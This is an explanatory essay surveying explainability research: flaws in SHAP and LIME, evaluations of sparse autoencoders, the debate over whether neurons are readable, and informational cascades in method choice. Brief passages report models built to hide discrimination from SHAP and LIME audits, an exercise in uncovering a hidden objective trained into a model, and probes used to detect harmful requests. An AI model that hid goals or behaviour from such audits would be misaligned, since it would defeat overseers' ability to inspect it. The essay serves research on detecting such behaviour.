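People who want the second answer can easily get the first by mistake. A tree trained to compute *x*₁ doesn't need to split on *x*₂, so TreeSHAP gives *x*₂ a score of zero, even in the variant usually described as conditional. Kumar and colleagues explain that the trees contain no information about how an unused column relates to the others.

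Each way of filling in absent inputs has a drawback. Drawing them independently means running the model on cases such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This is harmless when the formula is known, but a trained model may produce almost any output for a row unlike those it has seen, and those outputs still enter the scores. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how serious this can be by building models that discriminate illegally against real people but look fair in LIME and SHAP explanations. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a clean chart from either tool if the developer has a reason to hide something.

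Sampling absent inputs to be consistent with the known ones avoids impossible combinations, but it requires a model of how all the inputs relate to one another. It also makes the scores depend on which columns are in the table. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, *A* and *B*, each of which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, each gets a score of 0.375. Adding a column that copies *B* changes neither *A* nor the model's outputs, but it raises *A*'s score to 0.417 and gives *B* and its copy 0.167 each. Together, *B* and its copy now get less credit than *B* did alone.

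### Scores do not predict what a change will do

Many people who read a SHAP chart want to know what would happen if an input were different. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input *x*, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output of 2 − (*x* − 1)². The average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so their input has a SHAP score of +2. Any change in *x* would lower their output, but they might conclude from the score that a higher *x* would help them further.

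If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives all of them the same score, whatever their values. For example, with two inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets a score of 5, even though raising the first input by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising the second by 1 would add only 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such cases are not rare. For a model with a single input feature, the SHAP score at a point is the model's output there minus its average output over the background data. Changing the model only far from that point shifts the average and can give the score any value, while the model behaves exactly as before near the point. Two models can therefore have the same score at a point where one is rising and the other is falling.

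The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. It covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method whose scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and which scores each input in a purely additive model as if that input stood alone. The theorem assumes that the model could behave one way near the case being explained and another way further away, as neural networks can, and that some of the background data lies outside that neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a change near that case.

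This is a worst-case result, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments SHAP's guesses were also near random for networks trained on real data. The tasks were to guess which way to move an input and which inputs mattered locally. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than SHAP. On the three image datasets, where each input was a single pixel, every method was close to chance. The tasks favoured methods that examine only the input's surroundings, but people who want to know what to change often face tasks like these.

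Scores near zero can lead to the same mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the scores, though it may still be true.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose ten pixels of an X-ray might contain a watermark, and we want to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If we know a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. That many runs would take a long time on a slow model, but trying a few specific input changes on a loan model with a dozen columns takes almost no time.

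### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

Huang and Marques-Silva made a more basic objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call an input relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They showed that even exact Shapley values can give a relevant input a score of zero and an irrelevant one a higher score, so the problem can't be due to KernelSHAP's approximations.

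*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows how this happens with a two-input table. All four rows are equally likely, and for one value of the table's parameter, the outputs are:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output in the last row, where *x*₁ is 1. That makes the output 1 whatever *x*₂ is, yet *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 0.5. With neither input known, the expected output is 0.5, and learning *x*₁ raises it to 1. If we learn *x*₂ first, the expected output is 1.5, and learning *x*₁ then lowers it to 1. The gain and loss of 0.5 cancel out, which gives *x*₁ its score of 0. Because the inputs here are independent, the scores are the same however we fill in the absent ones.

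The table's designers chose its outputs to produce this effect. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with numeric outputs, including smooth models and models with a limit on how steeply their outputs change. These proofs show that bad cases exist in each class, but not how often they occur in models that people train.

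One can also defend the scores in the table as a correct answer to a different question. Someone who knows neither input does learn something about the output from *x*₂, because *x*₂ matters a great deal when *x*₁ is 0. Readers go wrong when they take "most important" to mean "what decided this case", which is a natural way to read a bar chart.

The critics' correction keeps the Shapley formula but changes *v*(*S*), the value given to each set of inputs *S*. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the prediction, or one close enough to it, and to 0 otherwise. In the table above, *x*₁ then scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. An irrelevant input always scores 0, because adding it to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction never changes that.

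On ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, the new scores' rankings had essentially no correlation with those of the SHAP package. This is strong evidence that the two definitions measure different things, but nobody used the rankings to make a decision, so the experiment cannot show which is more useful. The new scores also leave out the direction and size of each effect, which is much of what people want from a SHAP chart.

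Even with the repair, users must still decide which cases count. Checking every possible input is too slow for large models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check the guarantee against a sample of cases. In the example with two identical columns, if the sample consists of real data, every row with *x*₂ = 1 also has *x*₁ = 1. Fixing *x*₂ therefore appears to guarantee the output, and each input scores 0.5. If the sample also includes impossible rows, where the columns differ, the scores are 1 and 0.

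### How well SHAP and LIME summarise ordinary models

The best defence of both methods is that many models in use are simpler than the ones in these proofs. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Readers can understand that score without game theory, and the chart accurately describes what the model does. The chart is also accurate for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, and approximately accurate for a model that nearly does.

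Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this defence. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They used 13 real tabular datasets and four kinds of model (two tree-based models, a neural network and a support vector machine). Two of the methods they compared draw a curve for each input. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets an input to each possible value in turn, leaves the rest of the data unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in prediction between neighbouring values, which avoids most impossible combinations of inputs.

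SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer converted their output into one curve per input. For each input, they sorted the cases into 20 bins by the input's value and averaged its scores in each bin. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they first multiplied each one by the input's distance from its average. To predict a new case, they read a value off each input's curve and added the values together. They measured success by R², which is 1 if the summed curves match the original model perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average.

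| Method | R² with the curves simply added up | R² after rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP came closest to the original model and beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets. LIME came last, partly because its default settings shrink its coefficients, which made its curves too flat. Fitting one multiplier per curve recovered much of the loss (second column).

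Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether the binning alone could produce scores like these. They binned the model's own predictions, without using any explanation method, and got an R² of 0.781 after rescaling. SHAP, ALE and PDP all scored higher. LIME scored 0.762, so in this test its explanations preserved less of the model than a simple table of average predictions did. They used LIME's default settings without tuning them to each dataset, so a careful user might get better results.

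SHAP's lead disappeared when the inputs were independent. Selbæk and Hammer proved that the PDP curves are the best possible additive summary in that case, and SHAP was slightly worse on all five artificial datasets of that kind, by 0.005 on average. Real columns are nearly always correlated, so the result on real data is more useful. The choice between the two TreeSHAP variants made almost no difference on these datasets, although the identical columns show how much the underlying definitions can differ.

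These results don't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because a method can do well on one test and badly on the other. This comparison measures how well an explanation captures the model's overall shape across many cases, while the earlier experiments tested what happens when one input changes in one case. The comparison also adds up one curve per input, which cannot represent interactions, so it could not show whether a method reveals that two inputs matter only in combination.

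Ignoring interactions caused a fairly small drop in performance here. On the classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer scored each predictor by how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original models averaged 0.917, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. A readable additive model trained directly on the data reached 0.900. SHAP therefore preserves most of these models' predictive performance, but a bank that would accept a score 0.017 lower could use the additive model and would not need SHAP.

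### Which tasks each method suits

LIME is a reasonable choice for finding suspicious cues in text and images, where a person can judge each word or patch at a glance. A developer who finds "Posting" or a patch of snow at the top of the list can remove it and retest the model. Running LIME several times and at several kernel widths is worthwhile, because a cue that appears in only one run may be an accident of the settings. LIME is less suitable for comparing the size of an effect between cases or for summarising a whole model.

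SHAP suits people who want to divide a prediction among its inputs, or to summarise a tabular model across many cases, provided the model is close to additive. Users can check this beforehand by rebuilding the predictions as Selbæk and Hammer did. If the rebuilt predictor reproduces nearly all the variation in the model's outputs, the scores leave little out. Otherwise, the model probably relies on interactions, and examining combinations of inputs directly is better. Users must also choose how to fill in absent inputs. Independent draws suit a developer checking which columns the model uses, and conditional draws suit someone looking for columns that carry the same information as a protected trait.

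Neither LIME nor SHAP can reliably predict the effect of changing an input, so an applicant who wants to know what to change needs someone to try the changes on the model. The corrected scores of Marques-Silva and colleagues are better suited than SHAP's to showing which inputs were enough to determine the decision. An auditor still has to compare outcomes between groups, especially when the developer knows which explanation tool the auditor will use.

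## Sparse autoencoders, from leading method to disputed one

LIME and SHAP work from outside the model, which is often not enough for a large language model. For example, a developer can't tell from scores for the words in a request whether a chatbot recognised the request as dangerous before answering it. The developer has to look at the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to translate those activations into concepts that people can name.

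Today's language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Much of the computation happens in neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to that number. The most direct way to interpret a model is to label every neuron with whatever activates it, but for a long time this worked poorly.

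### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers found that one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and language models appeared to have many of them. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation.

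The leading explanation for this was the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations and has more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use for these tests, has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). So if one concept is active, a reading along another concept's direction picks up about 2% of it as noise.

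These stray signals are tolerable only while few concepts are active at once. Those from 100 equally strong concepts typically add up to a fifth of a full reading, and those from 2,000 would be about as large as the reading itself.

Superposition would make a neuron polysemantic, because the neuron would respond slightly to many unrelated concepts. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with two neurons and two concepts could place the concepts on the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. Two concepts fit in two dimensions, so rotating the axes would separate them. A dictionary needs more entries than the activation has dimensions only if the concepts outnumber the dimensions.

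### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* with one number for each latent, most of them zero. The decoder stores one direction for each latent and adds those directions up, in the amounts given by *z*, to rebuild the activation:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The *W*s are tables of learned weights, the *b*s are learned offsets, and *f* is a function that zeroes negative numbers, such as the ReLU. Developers run a large amount of text through the language model, collect its activations and adjust the SAE to minimise the average of

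$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. A common choice is 32 latents for every number in the activation, which comes to 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B. After training, a person or, more usually, another language model names each latent from the passages that activate it most.

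In a toy example, an activation has two numbers and the network uses three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The SAE has found all three directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with no bias terms. Only concept 2 is active, at strength 2, so the activation is (−1, 1.73).

| Latent | Direction | Match with the activation | After the ReLU | Contribution to the reconstruction |
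|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1.73) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Both numbers in the activation are far from zero, so someone reading them separately would see two active concepts, but the SAE uses only one latent. With λ at 0.1, the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. The loss would fall to 0.1975 if the latent's value were 1.95 instead of 2. The penalty therefore makes SAEs understate how strongly concepts are active, and later designs mostly replace it. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch at once. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed to be active, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

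The loss does not measure meaning, and the true concepts do not always give the lowest loss. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Using a separate latent for each concept adds a penalty of 0.2, but a single latent pointing along the sum would reconstruct the activation just as well with a penalty of 0.1. If the two concepts often occur together, training can favour a latent for the pair.

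### How the method became prominent

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In automated scoring, short descriptions fitted the latents better than they fitted neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. Within weeks, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examined about 4,000 SAE latents from a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Some of the latents responded to DNA sequences or legal language. A human rater scored neurons and latents out of 14 for how well an explanation fitted them. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

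In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* they described a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they set the latent's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to say it was the bridge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large SAEs that summer.

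These results showed that people could name latents, and that turning some of them up changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched their names. They were much weaker evidence that the latents were the concepts the model used, or that an SAE did any practical job better than a tool that needs fewer resources.

### Known features and random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data, which nobody could ensure for a real model. Then they checked how closely the nearest latent matched each true feature.

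In the more realistic version, some features appeared in one activation in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance (always guessing the average activation would explain 0%). But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

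TopK's near-perfect result shows that the easier task could be solved, so the data does not explain the other designs' poorer results. The experiment therefore does not show that SAEs fail as a class. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike the concepts in real text, and the toy case with two concepts suggests that correlation would probably make recovery harder.

The correct features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested those scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps, by keeping parts of the SAE random or nearly so instead of letting it learn them freely. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions started at random and could move only if their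 cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on activations taken mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B as it processed 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
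| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model writes a description of a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly. A second copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so chance is 0.5. The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful latent, and chance is again 0.5. For the editing score, researchers try to transfer latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

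The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated true feature, when chance would give about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they usually did worse than the ordinary SAE, so training the directions does help. Random decoder directions explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE at comparable settings.

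On concept detection, however, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70 in one set-up, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate this score, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with any given concept by chance. Even in the SAE with a random encoder, about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the weights of the language models. SAEs trained on these models got interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, but the text fed into it still has structure, and every occurrence of a word starts out as the same numbers. An SAE can pick up that structure and produce a latent that responds cleanly to a single word. Saliency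 maps could trace the outline of a bird for much the same reason. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random controls and measuring how abstract latents are, because a latent for one word is weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

The usual scores also don't show whether two SAEs have found the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the 500-million-token one on reconstruction and concept detection, and sometimes beat it on interpretability. But when a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B was trained on 5 million tokens, only 2% of its latents strictly matched a latent in the 500-million-token version. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Anyone whose argument depends on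 one named latent should therefore check that it reappears when the SAE is retrained, for the same reason that a bank should not trust a SHAP ranking from one training run. The instability may matter less for the dictionary as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly say they are not rejecting the method. That is fair, because if a sound dictionary and a largely random one get the same score, the score can't show that the sound one is bad. But the findings do remove much of the evidence that had made SAEs look good, so judgments of the method now depend more on the practical tests.

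### Tests on practical tasks

The main competitor in these tests is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A developer collects activations from examples with and without the property and fits one weight to each number in the activation. A probe needs labelled examples but very little computing, and the developer doesn't have to train a dictionary first.

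In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Linear probes were close to perfect on both the familiar and the new kinds. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes restricted to about 20 latents fitted them well but did clearly worse on the new kinds of request, which are the most important for a safety filter to catch. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, a decision that drew attention because the team had been one of the method's main developers.

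Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference in a comment on the post. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, which split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not yield probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the latents contain less information than the activations they come from, which puts SAE probes at a disadvantage. The model's concept of harmful intent might also differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, in which case an SAE could describe the model correctly and its probe could still do worse than an ordinary one.

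Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the update was based on several failed applications and known defects in SAEs, as well as this test. He would have accepted a narrow loss, but the wide gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

Marks is probably right that the test can't tell us whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. But the linear probe is more suitable for someone who needs to detect harmful requests, whichever explanation of the gap is correct.

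A result from one task may not hold for others, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets. It focused on conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and choosing among them all on validation data gave no consistent gain.

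*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, covers steering as well as detection. Steering a model means changing its internal activations so that it talks about, or avoids, a chosen concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations of examples without the concept from the average activations of examples with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

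The finding that steering works poorly has held up less well than the others. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model more likely to produce it. A latent can respond strongly to a concept but barely affect the output, and a name based on its strongest examples describes only what it responds to. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from choosing latents by their names.

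### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A linear probe needs labels, so it can only find what someone already suspects. SAEs don't need labels, and their defenders now mostly recommend them for discovery. A researcher can look through the latents that are active in a puzzling case and form a hypothesis. Nanda also regarded most of the good applications as this kind of discovery.

Even here, simpler methods have matched SAEs in several of the best-known examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find faulty datasets and misleading cues in them, then got similar results without SAEs. In an Anthropic exercise, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs helped, but Marks acknowledges that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

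Marks's favourite case involves a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Researchers picked out the latents that seemed to be about gender and switched them off, without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks takes this as a sign that the task was easier than it looked, and is now less confident that the technique will work on harder ones. Marks still argues that interpretability could in principle remove a known bias without labelled data that isolates it, which almost no other technique could do, but showing that this works in practice would require a harder case.

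Marks also thinks that many people had pursued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents, which might let them certify the model as safe. Those people have a lot to reconsider. Someone who treats an SAE as a sophisticated way of clustering activations has much less to reconsider, because clusters can suggest good hypotheses even if they aren't the model's true concepts. Before training an SAE, they would still want to compare it with sources of hypotheses that take fewer resources.

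### Are the neurons readable after all?

All of this assumes that individual neurons can't be usefully interpreted. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had worked on the early studies of InceptionV1 at OpenAI, disputed that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that the field misread its own founding examples and that neurons are mostly legible as they are. If that is right, the main reason for training a dictionary disappears.

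The essay is, by its own description, a working hypothesis. Goodfire also has a good deal to gain if people believe the claim. It sells interpretability products, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

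Cammarata's case begins with InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. According to the essay, this was because the network's design overloaded its later layers, not because of superposition. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under the superposition hypothesis, those networks should have had the messiest neurons, because they would have packed unrelated concepts together to save space. This result is probably the essay's best evidence, at least for image models.

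For language models, the claim rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, some 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things started with one function and branched out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

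This kind of branching makes the 90% figure hard to assess. With enough ingenuity, one can link almost any two uses of a neuron, and Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The GPT-2 project, which Cammarata had started, reported only 1.7%. The difference may be due to better models and tools, or to a more generous standard.

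Testing a description's predictions leaves less room for generous judgment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly lenient test. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen latents scored 0.87 on a similar one.

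In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could repair. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

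They also found that most neurons hardly matter at any given moment. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how far this extends. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. Within each of the four families of conventional models (those without experts), the share fell as the models grew, but the number rose.

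| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token, however good each label is, so a model made of readable neurons would still not be readable as a whole. The claim that individual neurons are readable could still be true, but inneratom-ai has yet to test it. A single behaviour may also depend on far fewer neurons than the whole prediction does. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. It has not yet run that check on the model that Goodfire tested.

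Established researchers mostly reacted coolly to the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. All three commented on the essay before its companion paper appeared.

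Another worry is that interpretability results depend on the text researchers use. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts where a dangerous behaviour would appear. The DeepMind team found the same weakness in its SAEs, which improved after training on chat data.

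The most favourable evidence has come from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

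Dictionaries could still be useful even if neurons were readable, because many SAEs, including those in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, work on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, since every layer writes to it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the residual stream still needed to be decomposed. Researchers could do that by training a dictionary on it or by tracing its contents back to the neurons that wrote them, but nobody has yet shown which is better.

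In practical use, neurons have so far done about as well as the history of SAEs would suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours researchers had hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers with labelled examples should probably still train a classifier, and use neurons when nobody knows what to label.

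## How citation spreads a method

A researcher who needs an explanation method rarely has time to test several. Looking up what similar papers used is quicker, and often sensible, because those methods may have been chosen for good reasons. But *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a whole field of sensible people can end up with the worse option this way. In an informational cascade, people stop acting on their own evidence because the choices they have seen others make outweigh it.

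### An example with two methods

Suppose method A is better than method B for some task, but researchers initially think either is equally likely to be better. They choose between the methods one at a time. Each runs a small private trial, which favors the better method two times in three. Each also sees which methods earlier researchers chose, but not their trial results. They pick whichever method has more evidence behind it, and in a tie they follow their own trial.

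The first researcher has only one trial to go on and follows it. The second also follows their own trial, because a result that disagrees with the first researcher's choice only produces a tie. Their choices therefore reveal the results of both trials.

If the first two researchers both chose B, the third chooses B even after a trial that favours A, because the count is two to one in favour of B. The fourth can work out that the third would have chosen B whatever the trial showed, so the third's choice adds no evidence. The fourth and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third.

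| First two trials | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour A, the better method | 4/9 | Everyone chooses A |
| One favours each | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh |
| Both favour B, the worse method | 1/9 | Everyone chooses B |

A cascade on A is four times as likely as one on B, so the field settles on B, the worse method, one time in five. By the tenth researcher, a cascade has started about 98% of the time.

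The private trials contain far more information than the field uses. If 101 researchers pooled their trials and went with the majority, they would pick the worse method less than one time in a thousand. In a cascade, the later researchers' trials never affect anyone's choice. A hundred papers in a row using B are therefore only as much evidence as two trials in its favour. They make it 80% likely that B is better, and another thousand papers would not change that figure.

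### Where science differs from the model

The model fits best when papers name their method but don't give reasons for choosing it. A researcher who tried LIME, disliked the results and switched to SHAP will probably report only the SHAP chart. As in the model, readers see the choice but never learn about the LIME trial.

But researchers can also run tests in public and publish failures, and in the model even a little public evidence can end a cascade. Suppose everyone is choosing B, which leads by the equivalent of two trials. If someone publishes a single trial that favours A, B's lead falls to one. The next researcher whose own trial favours A then has a tie, and chooses A. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this research, lists this fragility among the main theoretical findings, along with inaccurate decisions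 and poor use of the available information.

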